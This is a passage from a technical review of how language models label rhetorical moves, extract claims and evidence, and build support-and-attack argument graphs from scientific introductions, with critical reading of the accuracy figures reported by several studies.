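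Yu, Bondi and Hyland (2024), in *Can GPT-4 learn to analyze moves in research article abstracts?*, asked GPT-4 to label sentences in linguistics abstracts as background, purpose, method, results or conclusion, which is also their usual order. In a test on 100 abstracts, GPT-4 wrongly labeled the first sentence as background 29 times when the prompt included two worked examples. Many of these sentences contained phrases that clearly signal a purpose, such as "this article examines". With eight examples, GPT-4 made the error 14 times.

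The choice of examples seems to matter as well as the number. On ten difficult abstracts, accuracy rose from 72.0% with no examples to 90.7% with four, then fell to 84.0% with five and 82.7% with six. Yu and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the examples they had just added began with background sentences. They then added two that began differently, and accuracy rose to 93.3%. Judging by the percentages, the ten abstracts contain only about 75 sentences, so the fall came from six more misclassified sentences and could be partly chance.

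The wording of the instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to annotate an abstract "with the five rhetorical moves", it annotated as if the abstract had to contain all five. Asking it to annotate each sentence solved the problem.

The accuracy figures from this study are probably too high. Two people judged labels that GPT-4 had assigned, and they disagreed with each other on only 12 of 678 sentences. Judges who see a proposed label may accept it if it is defensible, even if they would have chosen another. The students and GPT-5.5 had a harder test, because the expert had labelled the linguistics introductions without seeing their answers.

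### Models that write introductions

Sadallah and colleagues found a similar tendency when they asked models to write introductions. For each of the 76 papers, they gave four models the content without the introduction, plus details of the works the original introduction cited. Each model wrote one version from a basic prompt and another from a prompt that also defined the CARS moves and steps, for a total of 608 introductions. GPT-5.5 labelled these and the originals with the procedure above.

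Of the originals, 28% leave out a whole move. Nineteen establish no niche, 32 state no explicit gap, and 10 never claim that the topic is central. In each of these groups, 86% to 96% of the versions generated by the models add the missing element.

The models also ordered the moves more conventionally than human authors did. None of the 608 generated introductions opens by presenting the study, whereas some of the originals do. When a generated introduction returns to an earlier move, it goes from the niche back to the territory 89% of the time, usually to review more literature. The originals do this in 57% of their returns, and they also go back to the territory after announcing the study.

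Adding the CARS definitions made the generated introductions more rigid, even though the prompt said that the moves could come in any order. In a sample of 60 papers, 15% of the originals go straight through the three moves in textbook order. Claude's versions did so 13% of the time with the basic prompt and 63% with the definitions. Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the models follow the order in which the prompt lists the moves. Knowing the CARS model doesn't seem to affect human authors this way. An expert examined the introductions of four papers in the corpus whose authors write about such moves, and none follows the standard order.

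These results are about how models write, so they are only indirect evidence of how models label existing text. A model that adds a gap when writing an introduction may still recognize that a published one has none. But the annotation prompt also includes the full CARS definitions, which caused the rigid order in the writing experiment. If the wheat introduction had no sentence (4), a model with the same tendency might label (3) as indicating a gap, because (3) mentions success in rice and not in wheat. The extracted argument would then contain a step that is not in the introduction.

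The pull toward the textbook order can't be overwhelming in GPT-5.5's labelling, since its labels show two thirds of the original introductions returning to an earlier move and more than a quarter omitting one. Comparing how many introductions follow that order in the expert's labels and in the model's would test this more directly. Anyone using such a prompt can also include worked examples that omit a move or begin with the study itself. The three examples in the GPT-5.5 prompt were chosen to mix coarse and fine divisions, so they may not vary in the order of moves.

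### Using two models to find errors

Running a second model is another way to catch mistakes. In *Enhancing LLM-assisted move annotation*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label 800 linguistics abstracts, and people then checked the sentences the models labeled differently. Some of the models' errors were similar and others were different, and the human checks improved accuracy significantly. The researchers warn that relying on a single model may repeat the same type of error throughout a corpus.

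*Assessing LLM-assisted genre analysis beyond the English context* reports a test of the same approach on 30 Italian statements by chief executives about corporate social responsibility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than GPT-4o in every test, and accuracy passed 90% once people had settled the disagreements. But in the linguistics introductions, an OpenAI model did better than a Claude model, so rankings may not carry over between kinds of text or generations of models.

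This works better when the two models share fewer errors. Suppose each model assigns the wrong move to 10% of sentences. If they never make the same mistake on the same sentence, they disagree on up to 20% of sentences, and a careful person who checks those can correct every error. If half of each model's errors are identical to the other's, they disagree on up to 10%, and 5% of the labels remain wrong without anyone noticing. The models may well share a bias toward the textbook order, since the CARS definitions made all four models in the writing experiment return to earlier moves less often. Checking a random sample of the sentences on which the models agree would help to roughly estimate how many shared errors remain.

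### Other fields, and what a label leaves out

The results for GPT-5.5 come from one discipline, and introductions vary a great deal between disciplines. For example, the expert found no counter-claiming in the linguistics corpus, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5.5 recognizes this step, which is fairly common in biology. The typical order of steps also differs between disciplines. The most common sequence of three steps in the linguistics originals alternates between reviewing research and generalizing about the topic, and it appears in only a quarter of them. Even within applied linguistics, two subfields used "different and almost unrelated" move structures, according to a 2007 study by Ozturk that Sadallah and colleagues cite.

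Someone in another field should therefore have a specialist label a few dozen introductions and test the model on those before relying on it. The corpus is also small, at 76 papers, so the model's accuracy on rare steps is uncertain even for linguistics.

A correct label also doesn't show whether the reasoning in a passage is sound, as the seaweed version of the wheat introduction illustrates. Sentence (4) would keep its label even if a dozen groups had already run the test. Sadallah and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that the CARS model does not analyse the claims in a passage, the evidence for them, or the general rules that connect the two.

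## Finding the claims and the evidence offered for them

A move label covers a whole passage, but anyone who wants to check the argument needs a list of individual claims and the evidence for each. Before asking a model for that list, they have to decide whether it should contain quotations or paraphrases, whether each item should be a whole sentence or part of one, and whether to include claims that the authors attribute to other people. Two correct lists can share few items if they were made under different rules.

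### Quoting, rewriting and splitting

Suppose the wheat authors had put half of their introduction into one sentence:

> Resistance genes last longer in rice (ref. 4), so we inserted gene G into wheat, and it stayed healthy for five seasons.

Quoting the whole sentence is safest, because a program can confirm that the words occur in the paper. But the sentence contains a reported claim, a description of what the authors did, and a result, so no single label fits it. Splitting it leaves fragments that don't make sense on their own, such as "it stayed healthy for five seasons", so the model usually has to rewrite them.

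| Extracted statement | Type | What the rewriting has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance genes last longer in rice than ... | Reported claim | The authors don't finish the comparison |
| The authors inserted gene G into wheat | Action, which nobody would dispute | Who "we" are |
| Wheat with gene G stayed healthy for five seasons | Own claim | Whether "it" is the wheat or the gene |

The first row is the risky one because "longer than fungicides do" and "longer than in wheat" are equally grammatical, but the former would make the statement a reason for the experiment and the latter a reason against it. Splitting also removes the word "so", the only explicit sign that the authors offer the first statement as a reason for the second.

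Prompts often require models to both split and rewrite text. The prompt in *PaperTrail* (2026), a system that answers questions about papers and shows the claims behind each answer, requires "atomic" claims, each making a single indivisible assertion. Each claim must also make sense without the surrounding text, and the model may not add outside information. The last two requirements conflict when the authors have left something out, as with the rice comparison.

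One remedy is to keep a quotation next to each rewritten claim. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method for summarizing several documents in which the model returns both, and an ordinary program searches the document for the quotation. If the program can't find a close enough match, it discards the claim. The model doesn't report where the quotation is, because models tend to miscount positions. The search catches invented quotations but not bad rewriting. For example, "Resistance genes last longer in rice" is in the wheat paper, so the program would accept a rewritten claim that adds "than in wheat". To catch such errors, the method also scores whether the quotation supports the rewritten claim.

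Recent models seem to split text into claims well. *Peerify* (2026) tested models on dividing peer reviews into atomic claims. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.915, against 0.707 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's errors were mostly missed claims, as its precision was 0.889, which implies a recall of about 0.59. Introductions may be harder to split because reviewers write more bluntly than authors do.

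### Own claims and reported claims

Many extraction projects collect only a paper's own contributions. *Drift Inspector* (2026), which tracks how contributions to language-processing research change, instructs its model to leave out background, motivation, claims about earlier work and anything doubtful. *RIGOURATE* also discards background and references to earlier work. Under such rules, a model would keep sentence (6) of the original wheat introduction and perhaps (5), but it would drop (1) to (4), which are the authors' whole case for doing the study. Someone who wants the argument of an introduction therefore needs the reported claims too, labelled to distinguish them from the authors' own.

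Current models appear to make this distinction well, at least in machine learning. In *RIGOURATE*, eight open models voted on every sentence in the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers and selected 10,641 as the papers' own claims. The researchers checked 200 random sentences and agreed with the models on more than 98%. Teufel and Moens's annotators found a similar distinction much harder, but they had to choose among seven labels themselves instead of checking labels already assigned.

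### Claims about named methods and datasets

Verma and colleagues count only contestable assertions about a method, dataset or similar entity as claims. A program first marks the entities, which occur in 59% of the sentences in the papers' main text. An annotator then records each claim as a subject, a predicate and, usually, an object. For "our model beats a standard classifier on film reviews", the subject is the model, the predicate is *outperforms*, and the object is the classifier. Annotators choose from twelve predicates, including *improves*, *requires* and *fails-on*, and a thirteenth option for everything else.

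Four computational linguists annotated 300 sentences from sentiment-analysis papers, and all four labelled 60 of them. The published agreement figures leave out the annotator who had worked on the guidelines. The other three agreed most on whether there was a claim (alpha 0.80), moderately on its subject (0.64) and object (0.65), and least on its predicate (0.46). Over half of the disagreements about predicates involved the "everything else" option. For the claim that a certain kind of information "complements" another, one annotator chose "everything else", another chose *is-suited-for*, and the third chose *is-comparable-to*.

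The researchers then gave the task to three mid-sized open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, without any worked examples of their own to train on. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads the title, abstract, introduction, headings and conclusion, and writes a short card listing the paper's main claims, methods and datasets.
2. It reads each candidate sentence within its full section, decides whether the sentence contains a claim, and fills in the subject, predicate and object.
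3. A program replaces phrases such as "our model" with the name on the card.

A majority vote of the three models reached an F1 of 0.864 on the 294 usable sentences and misclassified 30 of them. These figures imply that the vote found about 95 of the 113 sentences with claims and wrongly flagged about 12 of the other 181. Voting helped because the models seldom made the same mistake. All three missed the same claim in only two cases and flagged the same non-claim in only two.

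The models did less well at describing the claims. Qwen did best when the models had found the right sentence, with F1 scores of 0.79 for subjects, 0.60 for predicates and 0.55 for objects. All three models also tended to find more claims per sentence than the annotators did, which lowered their precision. The annotators agreed on the number of claims in 93% of the sentences they shared.

These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on introductions. Only 35 of the 300 sentences came from introductions and related-work sections, while 175 came from the results and later sections, and 95% of the recorded claims were own claims. The test therefore mostly measures how well models find what authors say about their own results. The models also seem to do worse where authors summarize. Qwen found 76% of the claims in results and later sections but only 42% of those in abstracts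 and conclusions.

The predicates also fit introductions poorly. Most describe how well something performs, and none describes a gap in the research, so "Nobody has tested them in wheat" would fall under "everything else", the category where the annotators disagreed most.

### When extra claims are mistakes

Extracting too much can be a real error or only a difference in definition. Verma and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a much smaller model they had trained on the votes of the three larger ones. On their own sample of papers, it had scored about as well as the vote, with an F1 of 0.877. They ran it on ClaimFlow, a collection of central claims from 388 language-processing papers. ClaimFlow draws on abstracts, introductions and conclusions, so it is closer to the present task than their own sample.

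DeBERTa found at least one supporting sentence for 62% of ClaimFlow's central claims. It also flagged many sentences that ClaimFlow doesn't list. A person reviewed 50 of these without knowing how they had been classified, and judged 78% of them to be claims under Verma and colleagues' definition. The same person reviewed 50 sentences that ClaimFlow lists but DeBERTa had not flagged, and judged that only 3 met the definition. Most of the rest described a procedure or announced a contribution with words such as "we propose".

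So most of the disagreement came from the definitions, since ClaimFlow looks for a few central claims per paper and DeBERTa looks for every contestable one. But leaving out "we propose" sentences is a serious problem for introductions, because such a sentence is often the only one that expresses the conclusion of the argument, as (5) does in the wheat introduction. A prompt for introductions should ask for these sentences separately, even though few readers would dispute them.

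### Why 99% accuracy can mean little

Finding evidence is harder to score than finding claims, because nearly every sentence in a paper is irrelevant to any given claim. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona tested both tasks. For claims, models received the numbered sentences of grant abstracts and had to pick out those that make an empirically testable claim. OpenAI's o3 reached an F1 of 92.0 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 91.0. Like introductions, grant abstracts argue for a study, but much of their text describes plans. In the reference labels for one abstract on layered materials, two sentences about the state of the field count as claims and the five about the proposed work do not.

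For evidence, models received a claim and a sentence from a biomedical abstract, and labelled the sentence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. On this test, o3 had 99% accuracy but an F1 of 49.8. Of the 200 pairs, 196 are irrelevant, 2 supporting and 2 contradicting, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would be 98% accurate. Its F1 would be 99 out of 100 for "irrelevant" (precision 0.98, recall 1) and 0 for each of the other two labels, which it would never find, giving an average of 33.

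The program would find no evidence, yet its accuracy would be only one point below o3's. The F1 scores are further apart, but they depend on four relevant pairs, so a different answer on one of them could move the average by many points. The published figures are also not quite consistent. With 198 of these 200 pairs correct, the average F1 over the three labels would be at least about 55, so the researchers may have averaged F1 in another way or scored a slightly different sample. The result is therefore a weak measure of how well o3 finds evidence.

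Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that models need special training for scientific argument, and they trained two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, in three stages. First, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions with their correct answers, and it wrote a few sentences of reasoning leading to each answer. Next, they fine-tuned the Llama models on this reasoning and the answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight responses to each question and a formula rewarded responses that were correct, consistent, based on the supplied text and properly formatted.

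Training raised the larger model's F1 on claim detection from 41 to over 90, about level with o3. The written reasoning seems to have helped, since the smaller model's accuracy after fine-tuning was 93.5% with it and 48.3% without it.

On evidence detection, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 12.5% to 99.5%, but its F1 ended at 33.3, almost exactly the score for always answering "irrelevant". It had probably learned to give that answer every time, since 246 of its 250 training pairs were irrelevant. A fair test would need many more relevant pairs for both training and scoring. It would also need newer models, because all those tested date from 2025 or earlier.

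### Searching a whole paper

A more realistic test gives the model a complete paper and asks for both the claims and their evidence. *Can AI Validate Science?* introduced such a test, CLAIM-BENCH, which contains 346 claim-evidence pairs that doctoral students marked in 100 AI papers from 2024. Its creators tried three ways of prompting six models:

- **One pass:** a single prompt asks for all the claims, their evidence, and a judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient.
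- **Three passes:** one prompt asks for the claims, a second for the evidence for all of them, and a third for the judgements.
- **Claim by claim:** after listing the claims, the model searches the paper again for each one.

The table gives each model's best results from any of the three.

| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Claims: F1 | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall | Evidence: F1 |
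|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemini (experimental) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The preprint of *Can AI Validate Science?* reports that two people who annotated the same 30 papers agreed with an F1 of 0.755 for claims and 0.659 for evidence. The best models therefore reached 78% of the human F1 for claims and 71% for evidence.

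Every model has lower precision on evidence than on claims, and the rarity of evidence alone could cause much of this gap. Suppose a paper has 1,000 sentences, 3 of which are evidence for its main claims, and a model classifies 99% of sentences of each kind correctly. It will probably find all 3 but also flag about 10 of the other 997, so its precision will be about 3/13, or 0.23. In addition, some of the passages counted as errors may be good evidence that the annotators didn't choose.

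The creators plot precision and recall for each prompting method without giving the values, but they report how recall changed with paper length. When Llama worked in one pass, its recall fell from about 0.60 on papers under 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 0.40 on those over 20,000. When it worked claim by claim, its recall stayed near 0.77 regardless of length. With three passes, Claude's recall was higher on longer papers, rising from about 0.72 on the shortest to 0.85 on the longest.

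Searching claim by claim also produces many more pairs. Claude returned 174 pairs in three passes and 639 claim by claim, almost twice as many as the annotators had marked. According to *Can AI Validate Science?*, the typical error in such lists is to pair a sentence that looks like a claim with one that looks like evidence but doesn't support it. Searching claim by claim is also slow for some models. Llama often needed more than 20 minutes per paper, while Claude took less than about three.

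### Why models miss distant evidence

The evidence for a claim can be hard to find because it may appear pages later and in different words. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. It claims on its first page that its models are "superior in quality" on two translation tasks. The evidence is on page 8, which gives scores of 28.4 and 41.0 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. To connect the two, a reader has to know what BLEU measures and that these scores beat the earlier ones.

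A likely reason for the misses is that a single prompt gives the model too much to do in one answer. It has to choose the claims, search the paper for evidence for each one and judge the results. Length made far less difference when the model searched for one claim at a time. Limited reading capacity doesn't explain the misses, because all six models could take in at least 128,000 tokens at once, several times the length of most of these papers.

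Models also favour claims and evidence with obvious wording. In one pass, 37% of the claims Claude selected were comparisons, which often contain words such as "outperforms", against 24% of the claims the annotators selected. The authors' interpretation of their findings made up 14% of the evidence the annotators marked, but never more than 5% of the evidence Claude or GPT-4 selected. These categories are approximate because Claude assigned them, both to the annotators' choices and to the models'. If the pattern is real, a list of extracted evidence will contain most of the numbers but few of the passages where the authors explain what the numbers mean.

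*Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) tests a harder version of the task, in which a model must find a paper's hypothesis and then the statistical result that bears on it. One model working from the full text reached an F1 of only 0.26 for hypotheses and 0.20 for evidence. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because the reference contains one hypothesis per paper and a model loses marks for finding a second genuine one. The researchers also removed tables and figures, where authors often put their statistics. In addition, a model that picks the wrong hypothesis will usually find the wrong evidence.

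### Reading only the introduction

A model that reads only the introduction avoids a long search through the full paper, but it misses evidence given elsewhere. When the introduction reports a claim from other work, it usually cites the paper that contains the data, while the data for the paper's own claims come in later sections. CLAIM-BENCH's rules don't allow evidence from the abstract or introduction, so a model limited to the introduction would score zero on the evidence half of the test.

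Much less is lost when the aim is to find a paper's main claims. Tan, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Citations*, measured this by comparing extracted claims with sentences in which later papers describe what the earlier one contributed, rather than by asking annotators which claims matter. Coverage is the share of those sentences that match some extracted claim, and precision is the share of extracted claims that match some sentence. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 490 computer science papers, first with instructions alone and then after fine-tuning it on claims that later papers had mentioned.

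| Text used | Precision, instructions only | Coverage, instructions only | Precision, fine-tuned | Coverage, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Introduction | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Results | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Full text | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Introductions did about as well as abstracts and far better than results sections. Using the full text raised coverage by more than 20 points but lowered precision, because the model also extracted many claims that no later author had mentioned.

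An unmatched claim can still be correct. Of 100 that Tan and colleagues examined, 60 introduced the name of a new model, which the later sentences gave too little context to match, and 30 gave specific numbers that later authors had left out. GPT-4 also did the matching, but its scores on a scale of 0 to 10 were within one point of human ratings for 92 of 100 sampled pairs. The main limitation for reconstructing an introduction's argument is that the test favors claims about a paper's contribution. Later authors would cite the wheat paper for gene G, but hardly ever for the statement that fungicides stop working.

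A sensible compromise is to take the claims from the introduction and search the rest of the paper for evidence. *RIGOURATE* does this for a paper's own claims. It numbers the sentences in the body, and the models return the numbers of the relevant sentences instead of copying text, which leaves less room for invented quotations. Some of the models also examine tables and figures. The researchers checked 100 random pairs of claims and possible evidence, and agreed with the models on more than 91% of them.

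### Newer models

The CLAIM-BENCH scores come from 2024 models, and current ones may do considerably better. The closest recent evidence is from a related task, copying specific data out of papers. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, found that most frontier models did this well when an expert had written the prompt. Prompts the models wrote themselves worked almost as well. The models still sometimes struggled with scientific context and nuance. The researchers recommend having several models repeat each extraction and having a person settle any disagreements.

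*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) comes with hand-made reference annotations, prompts and scoring code, and lists the articles in its five subject collections. Anyone who wants to test a current model on evidence in their own field can start from these materials.

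## Deciding which statements support or attack which

A list of claims and evidence leaves out which reasons the authors offer for which claims. To recover those connections, a model has to compare statements two at a time. Ruosch and colleagues define the task as a function that takes an ordered pair of different statements and returns one of three labels:

f(a, b) ∈ {support, attack, none}

f(a, b) = support means that a is a reason for b, so the order matters. In the wheat introduction, f(4, 5) = support, because the lack of tests in wheat is a reason for inserting the gene. But f(5, 4) = none, because inserting the gene is no reason to believe that nobody had tested it before. Labelling every ordered pair this way produces the whole graph of the argument.

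### Why false links pile up

The six wheat sentences form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Reader A's graph has four links, so the right answer for the other 26 pairs is "none". The share of unrelated pairs is larger in longer texts, because doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the number of pairs but may only double the number of links. An introduction of 31 sentences, about the average in the collection of Li and colleagues, has 930 ordered pairs. If it contains 30 links, 97% of the pairs are unrelated.

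Suppose a model recognizes 80% of true links and correctly rejects 90% of unrelated pairs. On the wheat introduction, it finds about three of the four links and adds about three false ones. On the longer introduction, it finds 24 links and adds 90 false ones, so its precision is 24/114, or 0.21.

### A word list against a small language model

Ruosch and colleagues compared three methods on 12 papers from Sci-Arg, the hand-labelled computer graphics corpus. They gave each method the statements that the annotators had marked, so the methods only had to label the pairs.

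The simplest method is a rule based on 24 words. Thirteen signal support, such as "because", "since" and "therefore", and eleven signal attack, such as "but", "however" and "despite". If two statements share a sentence that contains one of these words, the rule returns the matching label. Otherwise it returns "none". The second method is SciBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 24 other papers from the corpus. The third is Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers prompt it to name the relationship between two statements in one word. The few-shot prompt also includes five similar pairs with their labels, and the prompts with context include the full sentences around the statements.

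| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 0.554 | 0.372 | 0.437 |
| Fine-tuned SciBERT | 0.410 | 0.187 | 0.251 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 0.061 | 0.802 | 0.113 |
| Mistral, zero-shot with context | 0.065 | 0.850 | 0.119 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 0.141 | 0.095 | 0.109 |
| Mistral, few-shot with context | 0.099 | 0.217 | 0.132 |

For every 100 true links, zero-shot Mistral without context found about 80 and added about 1,235 false ones. A program that always answered "supports" would do almost as well. It would find 80% of the links in the test papers, because that is the share that are supports. Its precision would be about 0.055 if the test papers are similar to the pool of pairs from which the researchers drew their examples, where 5.5% of pairs are supports.

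The examples had the opposite effect on Mistral. Most of the examples it was given were probably labeled "none", because 93% of the pairs in the pool are unrelated. With these examples, Mistral missed more than 90% of the true links.

### What gave the rule its advantage

The rule's main advantage is probably that it requires both statements to be in the same sentence, which eliminates most unrelated pairs. This works well on Sci-Arg, where many links join two parts of the same sentence. Ruosch and colleagues point out that the rule also had access to the sentence around the statements, where a word like "because" often appears between them. But giving Mistral the full sentences raised its F1 by only 0.006 without examples and 0.023 with them.

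The rule would be almost useless on the wheat introduction. If each sentence is one statement, no two statements share a sentence, so the rule finds no links. If we split sentence (2) at "but", the rule finds the attack there but still misses all four reasons for the experiment. The "therefore" in (5) shows that a reason came earlier, but not which earlier sentences contain it.

Such words can mislead more sophisticated systems too. In a 2019 study cited by Ruosch and colleagues, Opitz and Frank found that a connecting word inside one statement can do this even when the other statement is elsewhere in the text. A system with this weakness might link (5) to any sentence in the paper because (5) contains "therefore".

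The rule's score is also well below the 0.74 that Binder and colleagues' trained model reached on Sci-Arg with human-marked components. The scores aren't directly comparable, partly because Ruosch and colleagues left out two of the corpus's relation types, but the gap suggests that a trained model can do much better than the rule.

Mistral's result is weak evidence of how frontier models would perform. Mistral-7B dates from 2023, and the researchers chose it because a compressed version runs on a single graphics processor. It was also not given a chance to reason before answering, or definitions of the labels. A larger model did much better on a related task. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, models judged whether arguments from debate websites were for or against a thesis. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 69.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right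 91.9%.

### Links that end in a citation

Ruosch and colleagues also split the test links into links between two statements in the same paper and links with a citation at one end, which they call links across documents. They took the labels for links across documents from the citing paper, so a "support" label means that the citing authors use the cited work as support, not that anyone checked it.

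| Method | F1 within a paper | F1 across documents |
|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned SciBERT | 0.238 | 0.345 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 0.083 | 0.249 |
| Mistral, few-shot with context | 0.113 | 0.165 |

Surprisingly, SciBERT and zero-shot Mistral did better across documents, even though a citation such as "[12]" contains almost no information. The researchers conclude that the statement next to the citation must hold useful clues. A simpler explanation for Mistral is that almost all links to cited papers in Sci-Arg are supports, so a model that nearly always answers "supports" will label almost all of them correctly.

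### Why models miss attacks

Zero-shot Mistral found about 2 of the 404 attacks in the test papers (0.5%) and labelled nearly all the others as supports. SciBERT found 11% of the attacks. The rule found 37% of the attacks and 21% of the supports. Authors probably mark a contrast with "but" or "however" more consistently than they mark a reason with "because". The comparison is rough, since the rule's recalls for the two labels are inconsistent with its published overall recall.

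The task is difficult partly because attacks are rare, which is a particular problem for models that learn from labelled examples. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) tested this on student essays. Two sizes of RoBERTa, another small language model, were fine-tuned on data with only 160 attacks and reached F1 scores of 0.07 and 0.17 on attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which had no training on the essays, scored between 0.33 and 0.43. The test set has only 42 attacks, so a few different answers would change these scores noticeably.

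Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini models still did much worse on attacks than on supports, where they scored above 0.6. Recognizing an attack often means working out that two statements conflict even though neither contains a negative word. In the comparison that included GPT-5.2, the most common errors, about 6,900 across the models examined, involved sentences with a contrast. The models sometimes took the author's position from the words before "but" instead of the conclusion after it. One commenter professed strong support for gun rights but wanted to keep guns out of the wrong hands, and a model failed to classify this as an argument for regulation. A model that made the same mistake with sentence (2) would label the wheat authors as recommending fungicides.

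Models also have difficulty recognizing disagreement between scientists. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona showed models sentences from authors' replies to peer reviewers and asked whether, in each, the authors agreed with the reviewer's point, disputed it, or did neither. OpenAI's o3 was right 49.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.5%.

These errors matter in introductions because the case for a new study often depends on what is wrong with earlier ones. If a graph marks "fungicides stop working" as support for using fungicides, it no longer shows why the wheat experiment was needed.

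### Building the graph from the conclusion

Instead of asking about every pair, a model can start from the main conclusion and work backwards. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that does this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini:

1. The model lists the statements that belong to the argument, merges those that overlap, and rewrites the rest so that each makes sense alone.
2. It chooses the main conclusion.
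3. It rereads the text and names the statements that support or attack that conclusion. It then looks for the reasons for and against each of those statements, and continues until it finds no more.
4. It finds a place for any statement that is still unconnected.
5. It decides which premises work only in combination, adds implicit premises, and separates undercuts from other attacks.
6. The system removes shortcuts, such as a direct link from a to c when a already leads to c through b, and draws the graph.

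For the wheat introduction, the third step needs at most six questions instead of 30. To prevent circular arguments, the system doesn't let the model reuse a statement it has already placed, so the first answer can rule out a reasonable reading. If the model names (1), (2), (3) and (4) as reasons for (5), it can no longer attach (2) to (1), as Reader B did. The fourth step could also create false links. The system would look for somewhere to attach sentence (6), even though it is evidence for a claim the authors never state.

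The researchers first tested the system on 42 arguments from a textbook on argumentation. It identified the main conclusion correctly in 92.5% of cases, and 80.6% of the links were right. The 80.6% figure excludes arguments in which the system's graph and the textbook's shared fewer than two statements. Two people also rated the graphs from 1 to 3 for qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the text, and the averages were all above 2.8.

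These arguments average 332 characters, about the length of the wheat introduction, and cover everyday and philosophical topics. A real introduction is many times longer and requires specialist knowledge. The graphs also varied considerably from one run to the next, so the researchers suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent.

They then tested a simplified version on two standard collections, one of student essays and one of medical trial abstracts. The table compares it with a 2022 system by Morio and colleagues that was trained on labelled texts.

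| Finding links (F1, %) | Medical abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| New system, finding its own statements | 20.8 | 0.4 |
| New system, with human-marked statements | 51.5 | 22.9 |
| Trained system, finding its own statements | 39.7 | 55.7 |

The score of 0.4 mostly reflects the scoring rule, which requires a statement to match exactly the words the annotators chose. When the researchers accepted statements that overlapped by 80%, the F1 for finding statements was above 0.60 in both collections.

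Pirozelli and colleagues present the 51.5 on abstracts as an improvement of almost 12 points over the older trained system. The comparison isn't fair, because their system was given the statements, while the trained system had to find them. They also conclude that finding statements is the main bottleneck. That fits the abstracts better than the essays, where their system did less than half as well as the trained one even with the statements supplied. Part of that gap may come from the annotations. According to *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), the essay collection records links only within paragraphs, so a correct link between paragraphs would count as an error.

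### Labelling a known link is easier than finding one

Some of the highest published scores come from tests in which the model doesn't have to work out which statements are linked. In the comparison that included GPT-5.2, each item paired a comment or argument with a topic or thesis, and the model decided which side the comment or argument was on. On the debate websites, where GPT-5.2 scored high, the only options were "for" and "against". It was right for 78.0% of the online comments, where "no argument" was a third option.

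Some of the remaining errors may come from debatable labels. One of the researchers' annotators reviewed 442 comments about abortion for which GPT-5.2's label differed from the original, and preferred GPT-5.2's label for 87.

This task differs from linking statements in a paper because the test supplies the target statement. In the wheat introduction, "fungicides stop working within three seasons" clearly counts against relying on fungicides. It is harder to decide whether the authors offer it as a reason for the experiment, an explanation of the crop losses, or both.

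In Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona's tests on biomedical text, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored much higher when they knew that a passage was relevant to a claim and only had to decide whether it supported or contradicted the claim. On that task, o3's F1 was 86.5 out of 100, compared with 49.8 on the test in which most passages were irrelevant. Gemini's F1 fell from 87.0 to 43.5. Both of the lower scores are based on very few relevant pairs.

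A test can also hide the problem by leaving out most of the unrelated pairs. *The Argument is the Explanation* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.81 on short argumentative texts, on a test where about 40% of the pairs are unrelated. On such a test, the imaginary model from the start of this section would have a precision of 0.92 instead of 0.21.

Prompted models also seem generally prone to identifying arguments where there are none. Mistaking neutral comments for arguments was the most common error in the comparison that included GPT-5.2, which was among the models that made it most often. This could be a serious problem for introductions, which contain many neutral statements of background.

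### Asking about pairs or about the whole text

Asking about each pair separately keeps the questions simple, but it requires many model calls and can produce contradictory answers. For example, a model might label a as a reason for b and b as a reason for a, because it gives each answer without access to the other.

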